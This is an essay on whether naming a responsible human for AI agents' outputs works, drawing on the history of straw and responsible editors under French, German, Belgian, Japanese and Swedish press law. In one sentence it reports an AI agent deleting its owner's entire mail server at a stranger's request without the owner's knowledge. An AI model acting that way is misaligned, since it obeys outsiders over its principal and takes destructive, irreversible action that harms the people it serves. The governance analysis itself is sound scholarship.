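# Naming a Responsible Human for What AI Agents Produce

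## What it means to name someone responsible for an AI agent

The press laws of many countries require a newspaper to name a responsible editor, who answers in court for whatever it prints. A reader defamed by an article can sue that editor without working out who wrote it, shortened it or chose the headline. The rule is old, and some newspapers in the past named editors who did no editing and whose job was to serve any prison sentence.

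Several recent works on AI governance propose a similar rule for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human direction between them. If a customer complains about a late parcel, a chatbot writes a reply, while an agent may use its tools to look up the order, issue a refund, email the customer and close the file. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also defines an agent by its having tools with which it can act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. An agent's output is anything it produces that reaches other people, such as a text, a court filing, a code change, a message or a decision.

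### How much agents do unwatched

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures how hard a task an agent can finish alone. A model's "time horizon" is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software work and come with clear instructions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, since someone who already knew the project would be faster. An agent also fails half the time on tasks at the limit of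 its horizon, which matters to anyone who has to answer for the result.

In practice, people have let agents do less. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the typical stretch of work between one human message and the next lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many of them were still watching.

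Anthropic has since announced, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that from August 14 new sessions on its individual and team plans would no longer ask a person to approve each action by default. Instead, an automated classifier blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible. Claude Code asks the user again only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Another Anthropic study found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the program. The share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show some agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

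### Why the agent cannot answer for itself

A lawsuit needs a defendant whom the law recognises as a person, and a judgment can be collected only if that defendant has assets. An AI agent is neither a human being nor a company, and it owns nothing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that someone could technically give an agent control of a bank account and let it trade shares. The money would still belong to somebody else. Prison makes even less sense, because an agent has no body and its operator (the person or organisation that set it running) can quickly start an identical copy.

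Like AI agents, companies have no bodies, yet courts regularly fine them. The obstacle to holding an agent itself responsible is therefore partly a legal choice, and some of the rival liability schemes would give agents legal status and compulsory insurance. Until a legislature does that, a person or organisation has to answer for an agent's actions, and it is usually the organisation. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes Singapore's framework for agentic AI, launched in January 2026, which keeps organisations legally accountable for what their agents do.

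### The proposal, and three things it might deliver

Under the proposal, the organisation designates in advance a named person to answer for each agent or each output. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a scheme for managing the identities of AI systems inside companies, would give each AI identity a "Designated Human Accountability Owner". One of the risks it is meant to address is "Human Oversight Nominalism", or oversight in name only. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) want a clear human owner so that somebody can hit the kill switch when an agent keeps setting itself new tasks. They also say that organisations find it hard to oversee every agent and every decision.

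A rule can name a responsible person for each agent or for each output. Under a per-agent rule, one person answers for a stream of work they may never see, much as the registered keeper of a car answers for its parking fines. Under a per-output rule, somebody signs each item. The responsible editor combines the two, because one person is appointed once and is liable for every article.

There are two arguments for naming a responsible person even though the injured party can already sue the company. The first concerns what philosophers call the problem of many hands. When dozens of people have each contributed a little to a harm, each can point to the others, and naming someone in advance settles who is responsible. The second is that a person can lose a licence, savings or liberty, while a company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business. But the company usually has more money than any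 employee, and far more control over the system. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which deals with agents in small and medium-sized companies, assigns accountability to human roles and departments, so that the finance department owns a payment even if an agent prepared it. It warns against making employees "liability buffers for poorly designed systems", who are formally responsible but have no power in practice.

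Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three things that a named person might provide. The first is someone the injured party can sue. The second is a reason to take care, because the named person would rather not be sued. The third is a check before release, in which someone competent looks at the output and can hold it back.

A rule that requires a named responsible person can provide someone to sue and nothing else. In a hypothetical case, a town requires every letting agency that uses an AI agent to register a named person. One agency registers Mr Hale, a retired clerk, pays him a small monthly fee and buys a flat-rate insurance policy that covers any damages against him. Its AI agent sends 4,000 letters a week. One of them wrongly tells an employer that a tenant forged her references, and she loses her job. She sues Mr Hale and wins, and the insurer pays. But Mr Hale never saw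 the letter and had no means of stopping it. Reading every letter, at two minutes each, would have taken him 133 hours a week. He loses no money, and the agency pays the same premium the next year and changes nothing.

The tenant got her money, which matters. If the premium rose with every claim, the agency would also have a reason to take care, but Mr Hale would not.

Someone with money at stake can also take care long before there is any output to check, by refusing to deploy the agent or limiting whom it may write to. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on this idea. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves each reply, she loses the time the agent was meant to save. If she only reviews the general pattern afterwards, a confidential detail may already have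 gone to a journalist. Baum, Kiener and colleagues propose that she write down rules and values beforehand, including when the agent must stop and ask, then inspect the logs and revise the rules. Their account is philosophical, and how reliably agents follow such rules is a separate, empirical question, but the account does show that "a real check" need not mean reading everything the agent writes.

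### Responsibility that falls on no one

In 2004, Andreas Matthias named the worry behind all these proposals in *The responsibility gap*, arguing that learning machines would cause harms for which we could not justly hold anybody responsible. On his account, a person is responsible for an action only if they control it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual sets out what the machine will do, so whoever switches it on takes over control from the manufacturer and accepts the consequences. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

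A machine that goes on learning after its sale has no such manual. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this failure, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Better engineering could not have removed the problem either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Many of today's agents do not learn in this way while they work, but their behavior is similarly hard to predict because they meet web pages, strangers' messages and other agents that no designer foresaw. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge.

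In a footnote, Matthias also considered naming a responsible person, but dismissed the idea as the "trivial solution". His example was a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. One could require a human expert to verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. But the system is meant for places that have no such expert, and he wrote that nobody would need the machines if each one could have an expert.

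This objection is serious when checking an output takes as much work as producing it, but weak when checking takes much less. An editor can spend ten minutes reading an article that took two days to report, though that reading will not expose an invented source. The ratio of checking to production work varies by type of output, and much of the case for naming a responsible person depends on it.

A second reply is that Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, while the law often separates them. Under strict liability, a person is liable whether or not they knew of the wrong or were careless, so a legislature can close the gap for purposes of compensation by specifying who pays, but that does not settle whether the person deserves blame. Baum and colleagues defend a position in between, which they call strict moral answerability. On their view, the person who set the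 agent to work owes others an account of what it did, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Their argument would not apply to Mr Hale, who never had that opportunity.

### Responsibility that falls on a bystander

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) raises the opposite worry in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash.

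One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work, and two junior pilots, who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, suddenly had to fly one by hand. They pulled the nose up when they should have pushed it down. American news reports led with the pilots' confusion and typically mentioned only much later that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. A decades-old US federal rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft. Elish observes that although control has moved to software and its designers, responsibility has not.

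Elish's other main software example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software misclassified the pedestrian, and the vehicle's built-in emergency braking was off in self-driving mode. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, while the safety driver faced possible manslaughter charges. She may have been watching a video at the time, so she was hardly blameless. Elish objects that her share of the blame was out of proportion, because her job was to watch a machine that almost never needed help and then react within seconds, which decades of research show people do badly.

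Elish writes about public blame, mostly in America, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and inquiries had found the software error before the press took up the story. So automated systems risk creating a crumple zone, but they don't always create one. A law that names one person in advance closes Matthias's gap, but it can raise that risk, because it settles who will take the blame before anyone has asked who had control.

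### Reviewers who could refuse and do not

Some reviewers have the authority to reject an agent's work but rarely use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite other available evidence. A lawyer shows it when she approves an agent's citation even though the database open beside it lists no such case, or when the agent marks three risky clauses in a contract and she overlooks a fourth. It can affect even people who are trying hard. Rubber-stamp review is approval without an examination that could have led to refusal. It doesn't require a machine, since officials signed papers unread long before there were computers.

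An approval rate alone doesn't show whether the work was good or people rubber-stamped it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and most of those requests were probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which is more informative because it suggests that people do refuse when they can judge what they are shown. In an Anthropic experiment, testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing human approval with its own classifier, so it had an interest in the result.

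### Five questions for any such rule

Calling someone "responsible" for an AI agent settles very little about their role. The answers to five questions determine which of the three functions that person can perform, and whether they control what the agent produces, as an editor would, or are a "crumple zone" who takes the blame for failures they couldn't prevent.

1. Does the named person have the power to refuse? They must be able to hold back an output or stop the agent, and to do so without losing their job over it.

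2. Can they examine what they answer for? This takes time, skill and access to the evidence. A person who receives the equivalent of 27 hours of expert work and has half an hour for it can examine very little, unless the output comes with tests that are quick to run.

3. Do they have something to lose? Insurance, or an employer's promise to pay, can reduce the stake to nothing. A very large stake has its own cost, since capable people will decline the post and leave it to those who own too little to be worth suing.

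4. Does anyone else stay liable? Some press laws impose sole responsibility, meaning that only one person can be liable for a publication and everyone else who worked on it goes free. A company in that position has every reason to look for the cheapest signatory. If the company remains liable too, it has a reason to give the named person time and authority.

5. Is the liability ever enforced? A rule that has produced no cases may have made everyone careful, or nobody may be applying it. Enforcement also requires a defendant whom the injured party can find, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes agents that go on running after their owner has died, or whose owner hides behind anonymous shell companies.

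## Straw editors in the nineteenth century

The responsible editor replaced the censor. While officials read newspapers before printing and struck out what they disliked, the state had little need to find someone to punish after publication. Once this censorship ended, the police had to work out whom to charge for an unlawful article.

Sweden's constitution of 1809 forbade the authorities to obstruct a text before publication in any way and left unlawful content to the courts. The press act of 1810 ended all advance censorship, even of theology. According to *En mycket svensk historia*, a short history of Swedish press freedom (Nordin, 2023), the same act created the post of responsible editor for periodicals, while the author or publisher answered for a book. The post grew out of the principle of sole responsibility, which Sweden had adopted in 1766 and Gustav III had later abolished. The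 principle still normally applies in Sweden.

The French version came 18 years later and spread further. Otto Gerland's 1889 essay *Die strafrechtliche Haftung des verantwortlichen Redakteurs* traces the German responsible editor to a French law of 18 July 1828. Many French newspapers belonged to partnerships, and the law made the partners choose one or more *gérants responsables* (responsible managers) to represent them. A manager had to supervise or direct the editing, but he did not have to edit the paper himself. The police had to know who he was, and he signed one copy of every issue for the authorities to keep.

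Gerland calls this a kind of private censorship. The state could no longer maintain its own censors, so it made each newspaper supply one, and it could punish this private censor if he neglected his duties. Gerland thought it a happy invention. Baden copied it in 1831, Prussia in 1843 and Saxony in 1844. All the German press laws that followed the revolutions of 1848 included it too, though some held only the actual editor liable.

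His second reason for its spread is that newspapers had grown too large for any one person to take in, so it seemed natural to give one member of the staff the duty of watching over the contents. This is an odd reason, because that person could not have checked the whole paper.

### Three ways to hold an editor liable

Legislators disagreed about what the editor should answer for. Suppose a newspaper prints an unsigned article that falsely accuses a mayor of stealing from the poor fund, but the responsible editor has been ill and has not read it.

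Under the French rule, the manager was guilty. According to Gerland, he was not excused by illness, absence or any other reason for not knowing about the article, or even by being a straw man who could not have recognised a criminal article if he had read it. The manager was "a sort of scapegoat". This is strict liability, and its purpose was prevention. A manager who knows that no excuse will save him has good reason to read everything and to find a reliable deputy before he falls ill, but also to turn the job down.

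The Belgian constitution of 1831 allowed only one person to be punished for a press offence. Anyone in the chain from author to distributor could escape punishment by naming the person before him, however guilty he was himself. Even an editor who had read an accusation against a mayor and knew it was false could avoid punishment by naming the writer.

Gerland traces this rule to much older and harsher German law. Imperial statutes required officials to question the sellers of illegal books, and even the buyers, under torture if necessary, until they reached the author. When torture was no longer possible, later laws threatened the printer or publisher with the punishment for the offence itself unless he named the person before him in the chain. Under Dutch rule, the authorities in Belgium had punished anyone with any part in an offending publication. After the revolution of 1830, the Belgians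 wanted to make that impossible, so they turned this method of finding authors into a protection for everybody else. Many people praised the result as a model of wisdom, but Gerland thought that only Belgium's own history could justify it.

Under the Prussian rule, an editor's liability depended on what he had done wrong. If he knew what the article contained and printed it anyway, he was an offender or an accomplice. If he did not know, the court asked whether he had been careless, for instance by failing to appoint a deputy when he fell ill. Prussian courts several times acquitted blameless editors, including those whose typesetter had changed the text without their knowledge and those who had printed an insult that only an insider could have recognised. Italy still has a similar offence for editors who fail to check what they publish.

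The rules give an editor different reasons to read his paper. The French rule gives him the strongest reason, provided he has the power to hold an article back and something to lose. The Prussian rule rewards him for taking care, but the court has to find out how the newspaper office worked. The Belgian rule gives him hardly any reason to read, since he can clear himself of liability by naming the author. It would also fit AI agents badly, because if an agent wrote the article, the author is a machine, and courts or lawmakers would have to decide whether liability passes next to its operator or its developer.

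### The German law of 1874

The press law of the new German Empire drew on all three. It required every newspaper to print the name and address of a responsible editor on each issue. *Imperial Press Law (May 7, 1874)*, the English translation in German History in Documents and Images, calls him the "commissioning editor". He had to live in Germany and possess full civil rights. A paper could name several editors if it made clear which part each had edited, and it could name someone new for every issue.

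If a periodical published a criminal article, article 20 punished this editor as the perpetrator, "unless the assumption of guilt is ruled out due to special circumstances". The prosecutor did not have to show that the editor had written, approved or read the piece. Gerland describes article 20 as a rule for cases in which nobody could find the real offender, although its text contains no such condition. The editor had to show the special circumstances, but a judge who noticed them during the trial had to take them into account even if the editor did not raise them.

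The Reichsgericht, the empire's highest court, accepted only extraordinary circumstances that would have stopped even a conscientious editor from doing his job. An illness that made all editorial work impossible was enough, as was a typesetter's secret change. A slight illness was not, nor was a trip the editor had chosen to take, nor handing part of the work to a colleague whom the paper had not named.

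The editor also could not plead that he lacked the intelligence to understand the article or did not know the language in which it was written. The court held that the liability existed precisely for such cases. This made some sense, because if ignorance were a defence, newspapers would have a reason to appoint ignorant editors. But the ruling also meant that a publisher could hire a straw editor who was unable to read the paper and be confident that the court would accept him as the culprit. Once the prosecutor had a conviction, he had less reason to look for anyone else.

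An editor who escaped article 20 still faced a charge of carelessness under article 21, as did the publisher, the printer and the distributor. The penalty was a fine of up to 1,000 marks or up to a year's confinement, unless the accused proved that he had taken due care or could not have done so. Gerland's examples of carelessness include printing a trusted correspondent's article unread. The Belgian escape applied to this charge, so the accused went free if, before the first judgment, he named the author or someone earlier in the legal sequence, and that person was within reach of a German court.

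The responsible editor came first in that sequence and the publisher second, so the publisher could clear himself of carelessness by pointing to the editor he had hired. This gave him little reason to hire a good one.

The law did contain a provision against sham appointments. Under Article 18, a publisher who knowingly let the paper name the wrong person as editor could be fined up to 1,000 marks or imprisoned for up to six months. On Gerland's reading, however, the law did not require the responsible editor to have edited anything. It assumed that he normally would, much as someone who guarantees a loan will normally ask whether the borrower can pay, but he was liable simply because the paper had named him with his consent. The paper had named the wrong person only if he had not really taken on the liability. Appointing a straw editor who had agreed to the job would then have been lawful,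 unless he was mentally quite unfit for it.

### Loening's objection and Gerland's reply

Gerland was reviewing a book by Richard Loening, a law professor at Jena, who thought the arrangement was a disgrace. Loening objected that criminal law punishes people for what they have done, but this law convicted an editor of someone else's crime. It reminded him of the medieval rules that made one person answer for another. He thought it violated the general principles of criminal law in the harshest way and would revolt any jurist. He also blamed the judges, believing that they had misread the statute and were trying to set German law back by almost forty years.

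Gerland conceded that the rules were an exception to ordinary principles, but argued that the press needed one, as inns and the explosives trade did. A thought harms no one until somebody spreads it, so the law can reasonably place a special duty on whoever spreads it. Without that duty, an editor could publish whatever he liked while the anonymous author escaped liability.

He also had an argument from experience, which I find is the stronger one.

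Editors often tried to shift the blame by pretending they had not read an article, and some deliberately left a risky article unread to avoid responsibility for it. The Saxon chief prosecutor Schwarze, one of the main authors of the law, had told the Reichstag that accepting such excuses would mock the law and the public. Gerland answered the complaint that nobody could read all of a large newspaper by saying that such a paper should name several editors, such as one for politics and another for the arts pages. The editor of a small paper could read all of it.

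Strict liability removes any advantage an editor might gain by deliberately not reading. It does not resolve Loening's point about the straw editor, who gains nothing by reading because he has no power to change the text. Punishing him treats him as though he had control. Elish would later call this situation a moral crumple zone, although the straw editor differs in having agreed to it for pay.

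### Men who lent their names

The best-documented straw-editor arrangement was in Sweden. In 1812 the government gave itself the power to withdraw a newspaper's licence without going to court, and Nordin counts 64 withdrawals between 1813 and 1838. Twenty-nine of them came in the last three years, when the government was fighting *Aftonbladet*, usually regarded as Sweden's first modern daily, and its editor Lars Johan Hierta. Each time Hierta lost a licence, he could relaunch the paper under a slightly different name with a new responsible editor.

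Hierta signed contracts with his straw editors, promising not to print anything that could put them in prison and to pay them for the time they served if he did. This gave him a financial reason to hold back. He had to pay only once, perhaps because he otherwise kept his promise, or perhaps because the government preferred withdrawing licences to prosecuting.

The German word for the man who took the punishment is *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", because *sitzen*, to sit, also means to be in jail. Nobody appears to have counted how many there were or how long they served. The figures that do exist cover Social Democrats of every kind, not just editors. Hall (1974), in *By Other Means*, a study of the legal campaign against the Social Democratic Party, reports that between 1890 and the summer of 1895 the courts sentenced Social Democrats to at least 355 years in prison and a further 78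 years in penitentiaries, and fined them 148,598 marks. Hall also reports that the editors of three socialist papers went to prison for libel over their comments on a single perjury trial in Essen in 1895. Because the law let the court convict whoever had lent the issue his name, a conviction alone doesn't show whether the man had edited anything.

Prison was common enough that working editors bargained over it. Verein Arbeiterpresse's *Jahrbuch für Partei- und Gewerkschaftsangestellte* (1908), the yearbook of an association of socialist press employees, prints the contract terms that its members approved in 1900 by 125 votes to 15. An editor was to earn at least 1,800 marks a year. If he went to prison, the publisher would keep paying his salary, could not dismiss him, and would provide money for his own food and occupation in his cell. Afterwards he would get paid leave to recover. The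 publisher would also cover any financial loss from his legal liability. These were real editors with six-hour office days, not substitutes, but the terms show how a publisher could take on most of the financial burden of an editor's prison sentence.

Japan's government passed a newspaper ordinance and a libel law in 1875 to silence its critics. The first people it jailed were often the actual writers. *民権派記者たちの投獄記録*, Joos's study of three journalists' prison memoirs, describes Ueki Emori, a 21-year-old who served two months for an article he had sent to a newspaper. Narushima Ryūhoku, who ran the *Chōya Shinbun*, served four months for a satire on two of the officials behind the laws, and his colleague Suehiro Tetchō served eight months. Ueki listed about 25 fellow prisoners in his part of the jail, nearly all of them journalists. Narushima wrote a newspaper by hand there and slipped it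 into other cells.

Foreigners' accounts describe the substitutes. Henry Norman, in *The Real Japan*, writes of a "dummy editor" who accepted the punishment "for a small weekly consideration and the attraction of long periods of inactivity". In his account, the real editor tells the dummy about a planned attack on a minister and advises him to make his arrangements. Norman adds that the censors must have wondered how such illiterate and cheerful men wrote such subtle articles. He tells the story as a joke and names no newspaper, so it is good evidence that the practice was well known, but not of how common it was. Basil Hall Chamberlain's *Things Japanese* (1905) is the usual reference for the English name "prison editors". *Japan's First Newspaper Law* (2019) puts the number of journalists jailed or fined for opposing official policy in the hundreds, but there is no separate count of dummy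 editors.

### What a substitute costs

A newspaper gains by hiring a substitute when his wage and compensation come to less than the punishment would otherwise cost the paper. Suppose a German paper pays its real editor 1,800 marks a year, or 150 a month. The other figures here are invented. If the editor goes to prison, the paper pays him his salary plus 200 marks a month in compensation, and pays a replacement 150 marks a month, so each month of his sentence costs it 500 marks. A substitute charges 10 marks a week, or 520 a year, for the use of his name, plus 100 marks for each month he serves.

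If the paper expects four months of prison a year, punishment of the real editor costs it 2,000 marks, while the substitute costs 920. If it expects only one month, the real editor is cheaper, at 500 marks against 620. The substitute becomes cheaper once the expected months in prison per year exceed his yearly retainer divided by the monthly saving, here 520 ÷ 400, or 1.3 months.

Harsher sentences therefore make substitutes more attractive. If the courts double the expected punishment to eight months, the real editor costs 4,000 marks and the substitute 1,320.

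Using a substitute also changes what a paper prints. Suppose a scandalous article would bring in 300 marks of extra sales and, on average, one extra month in prison. If the real editor would serve the month, at a cost to the paper of 500 marks, the paper would lose 200 marks on the article and drops it. With a substitute, the month costs only 100 marks, so the paper gains 200 and prints the article. The threat of punishment now deters the owner only a fifth as much, and it would not deter the owner at all if the substitute worked for a flat fee.

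Fines work even less well against a man with no money. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A defendant is judgment-proof if he cannot pay what a court orders. Since he can lose no more than he owns, he has too little reason to prevent harm that would cost more than that.

Suppose a libel does 1,000 marks of damage and one issue in ten contains one. For 40 marks, an editor can have a lawyer read the issue, which halves the risk. The check is worth making because it prevents 50 marks of expected damage. Under strict liability, an editor who owns 1,000 marks will pay for the check, but one who owns 500 will not, since halving the risk saves him only 25. Under fault-based liability, the editor with 500 marks will pay for it, because a careful editor owes nothing and the check therefore removes his whole expected loss of 50 marks. An editor who owns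 40 marks will not pay for the check under either rule.

Shavell's reasoning thus somewhat supports the Prussian design over the French one when editors are poor but not destitute. For the destitute, the traditional remedy is prison, since even a penniless man can lose his liberty. The straw editor defeats this remedy too, because he has agreed in advance to go to prison for pay he finds acceptable. The 1874 law only partly tried to stop other people from paying an offender's fines. Article 16 banned newspapers from publicly appealing for money to cover the fines and sent any proceeds to the local poor-relief fund, but it did not stop an employer from paying privately.

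### Whether the evasion protected free speech

Whether a straw editor counts as a failure of the law, as assumed so far, depends on the law. Few people today would wish that Hierta had complied when the Swedish government used its power to withdraw licences. Nordin writes that this power violated the constitution, and Hierta's evasions helped to make it look ridiculous. The government stopped using it in 1838, and it formally disappeared in 1844. Fifteen years later, Herman Rydin, a professor of political science, wrote that the government had turned the power against every kind of criticism, and that the law had lost all respect because the press could get round it so easily.

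Making one person solely responsible could protect speech. Belgium adopted the rule in reaction to a government that had punished everyone it could connect with an article. If only one person can go to prison, the rest of the staff can write more freely, and naming a substitute as that person protects the editor too.

It is hard to tell how much protection substitutes gave in practice. They did not save Ueki, Narushima or Suehiro. Hall mentions that a socialist paper, the *Frankfurter Volksstimme*, blamed its timid coverage of the Essen trial on intimidation by threats of legal action. In Sweden, the courts themselves gave some protection. From 1815, a jury of nine decided press cases and needed six votes to convict. Nordin counts 43 prosecutions for offending foreign powers between 1810 and 1933, of which 18 ended in conviction, 16 in acquittal and 8 in dismissal, with one outcome unclear.

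But a substitute shields every article equally. The man who goes to prison for a joke about the emperor will also go to prison for a lie that ruins the mayor, and the paper then has little reason not to print another such lie. Most of the harms that people fear from AI agents, such as a false accusation in a letter or an invented precedent in a court filing, resemble the lie about the mayor. An agent that publishes criticism of a government is closer to Hierta's case, and a rule that made it easy to find and punish one person for such criticism could do harm even if nobody evaded it.

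## Sweden's responsible editor today

Swedish law had no good remedy when Hierta signed contracts with straw editors at *Aftonbladet*, but it has a better one now. *The Freedom of the Press Act* in the Swedish Code of Statutes, a constitutional law dating from 1949, keeps the responsible editor but makes the owner liable if that editor is a sham. A companion law, *Yttrandefrihetsgrundlagen*, reprinted in Svensk författningssamling in 2022, applies much the same system to broadcasts and many websites. Sweden has therefore tried using a responsible editor for publications that put out more than any editor can read.

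### Who can hold the post

Any publication planned to have at least four issues a year is a periodical and must have a responsible editor, appointed by its owner. The editor must be a human who lives in Sweden and cannot be a minor, bankrupt or under a trustee. PRV's *Responsible editor*, guidance from the patent office that used to keep the register, adds that foreign nationals can hold the post and that owners can appoint themselves. The owner must send the authorities proof that the editor qualifies and the editor's declaration accepting the post. The editor's name appears on every issue.

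These conditions make the responsible editor easy to find and sue, but they do not ensure that she can pay damages, since a person with no savings is not necessarily bankrupt.

In return for accepting liability, the responsible editor gets a veto. The Act lets her decide the contents so that "nothing may be printed therein against his or her will", and any restriction of that power is void, so a contract clause giving the board the final decision on the front page would have no legal effect. The owner could still replace her, because nothing in the Act's chapter on periodicals protects her from dismissal, but would then have to find someone else willing to accept liability for the article she refused to print.

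A responsible editor remains liable for the paper while she is ill, unless a deputy is acting for her. If she expects to be away for a month or more, she must hand her powers to a registered deputy, who is then liable in her place.

### What happens if the editor is a sham

The owner is liable if the periodical had no qualified editor when it appeared, if he had appointed the editor "for appearance's sake", or if the editor was clearly unable to use her powers. If nobody can establish who the owner was, liability passes to the printer, and in some cases to whoever distributed the periodical.

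For periodicals, liability thus passes to the people who own and produce the paper, not back to the author as in Belgium. An owner gains nothing by appointing an editor who cannot read, because a court that recognizes the appointment as a sham will hold the owner liable. Under such a rule, the letting agency that paid Mr Hale a monthly fee would itself have been liable for its agent's letters.

The rule is weak when the owner has paid a straw editor to keep quiet. An accused person who wants to argue that someone else is liable must do so before the main hearing, or the court may not consider it. Such an editor has no reason to raise the point, so the prosecutor or the injured party would have to suspect the arrangement and bring a case against the owner instead. The Act helps a little by letting the state prosecute a second person after the deadline if it prosecuted the first in time. It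 also punishes an unqualified person who lends a periodical their name, normally with a fine, but with up to a year in prison if a court has found the contents criminal.

A competent editor who has a real veto but never uses it is harder to deal with. She is not obviously a sham, and the Act treats her like any other editor.

### Knowledge that the law presumes

Whoever is liable under the Act "shall be deemed to have had knowledge of the content" and to have allowed its publication. This resembles the French rule of 1828, but a case against the editor of Samnytt, a Swedish news website, shows that Swedish courts also look at how much care a newsroom took.

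In September 2020, Samnytt published an article headlined "Suspected jihadist became journalist at Dagens Nyheter", with the journalist's name and photograph. He had come to Sweden from Syria in 2015. In a column for *Dagens Nyheter*, one of the country's largest newspapers, he had described the first three years of the revolution in his home town as "quite pleasant" despite frequent bombing by the regime. Samnytt asked what he had done there to earn the protection of two terrorist groups. The journalist privately prosecuted Samnytt's editor for defamation.

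A jury found gross defamation. The district court gave the editor a conditional sentence and day-fines, and ordered him to pay damages. The Supreme Court (Högsta domstolen) upheld the outcome in *Mål nr B 4923-22* (2022).

The court first held that publishing the claims would have been justifiable if they were true, since readers have an interest in knowing whether a journalist at a major newspaper has links to terrorists. The editor then had to show that the claims were true or that he had reasonable grounds for them. The legal presumption that he knew what was in the article partly helped him here, because the court held that he must therefore also get credit for whatever the newsroom knew and whatever checks it made. Serious accusations and wide circulation require more checking. Samnytt had made no real checks, so the editor's defence failed, and the lack of checks also counted towards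 treating the defamation as gross.

A Swedish editor can delegate the checking but remains liable for what is published. For defamation, at least, the law does not require her to read everything. It gives her a reason to build a newsroom that checks, which is more realistic to expect of someone in charge of a large publication. The same rule could work for an AI agent if a court accepted automated checks, such as a program that looks up every citation, as equivalent to a newsroom's. The judgment does not address whether they are equivalent.

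### What the rule buys

Sole responsibility protects a newspaper's sources as well as its staff, as Ruotsi explains in *Dubbelfel*, a 2024 article on Swedish press law. It does not protect sources who commit certain serious offences against national security, deliberately hand over secret official documents, or deliberately break some duties of confidentiality.

A named defendant also makes anonymity workable. Because the court already knows whom to try, it does not need to find out who wrote or leaked the article, and the Freedom of the Press Act forbids anyone to inquire into it in a case about liability. With a few exceptions, public authorities may not look for a newspaper's sources either. Staff must keep a source's identity secret and can be fined or imprisoned for up to a year if they don't.

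Swedish courts have convicted journalists of exposing anonymous sources. In 2008, the newspaper *Norra Skåne* interviewed an anonymous "spokesman" for a vigilante group, then printed his name and picture four days later because it had learned of his involvement in a far-right party. The Supreme Court upheld the editor's conviction in 2012. Three years later, it convicted a reporter, a photographer and a night editor at *Göteborgs-Posten* for carelessly publishing a recognisable picture of a rape victim who had spoken to the paper anonymously. All four received day-fines. Ruotsi argues that the court applied the wrong provision both times and that the three *Göteborgs-Posten* journalists had committed no offence under the right one, so even specialists can disagree about whom sole responsibility protects.

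The injured person can find the defendant's name printed in the paper. The state can act faster, which matters because it normally has only six months from publication to prosecute over a periodical. The editor's sole responsibility is less absolute for damages than for punishment, since the injured person can also claim damages from the company that owns the publication.

Much of this bargain would be pointless for an AI agent's output, because fear of prison doesn't keep an agent from writing, and a letter about a refund seldom has a confidential source. A law that released the company from responsibility because it had named somebody would protect the company without making public speech any freer. The bargain would still serve a purpose when a newspaper uses an agent to sort leaked documents, because the person who leaked them still needs protection.

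### Few prosecutions

Only the Chancellor of Justice, a senior legal officer of the government, can prosecute press offences on behalf of the state. For defamation, the injured person can also bring a private prosecution, as the journalist in the Samnytt case did. A jury decides whether the publication is criminal unless both sides agree to do without one. The judges can overrule a jury's conviction but not its acquittal. The Act requires everyone who applies it to bear in mind that press freedom is fundamental to a free society and, when in doubt, to "acquit rather than convict".

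As a result, there are very few defamation cases. Schultz, a law professor, notes in *14 dagar av ostoppbar terror* (2018) that the Chancellor had prosecuted defamation only a handful of times in several decades, and that convictions for defamation in constitutionally protected media were very unusual. By comparison, there are nearly 8,000 registrations, though one person can be the editor of several. Mediemyndigheten, the media authority, took over the periodicals from the patent office in January 2025. Its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025* (2026), counts 4,872 periodicals with valid certificates, 1,534 databases (roughly, websites) belonging to traditional media companies, and 1,586 other databases with certificates.

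The low number of cases is hard to interpret. Editors may be careful because they are liable, or the Chancellor may leave most victims to bring their own cases. Sweden also has a press ethics system outside the courts, which criticises papers without punishing anyone and may settle complaints that would otherwise become lawsuits.

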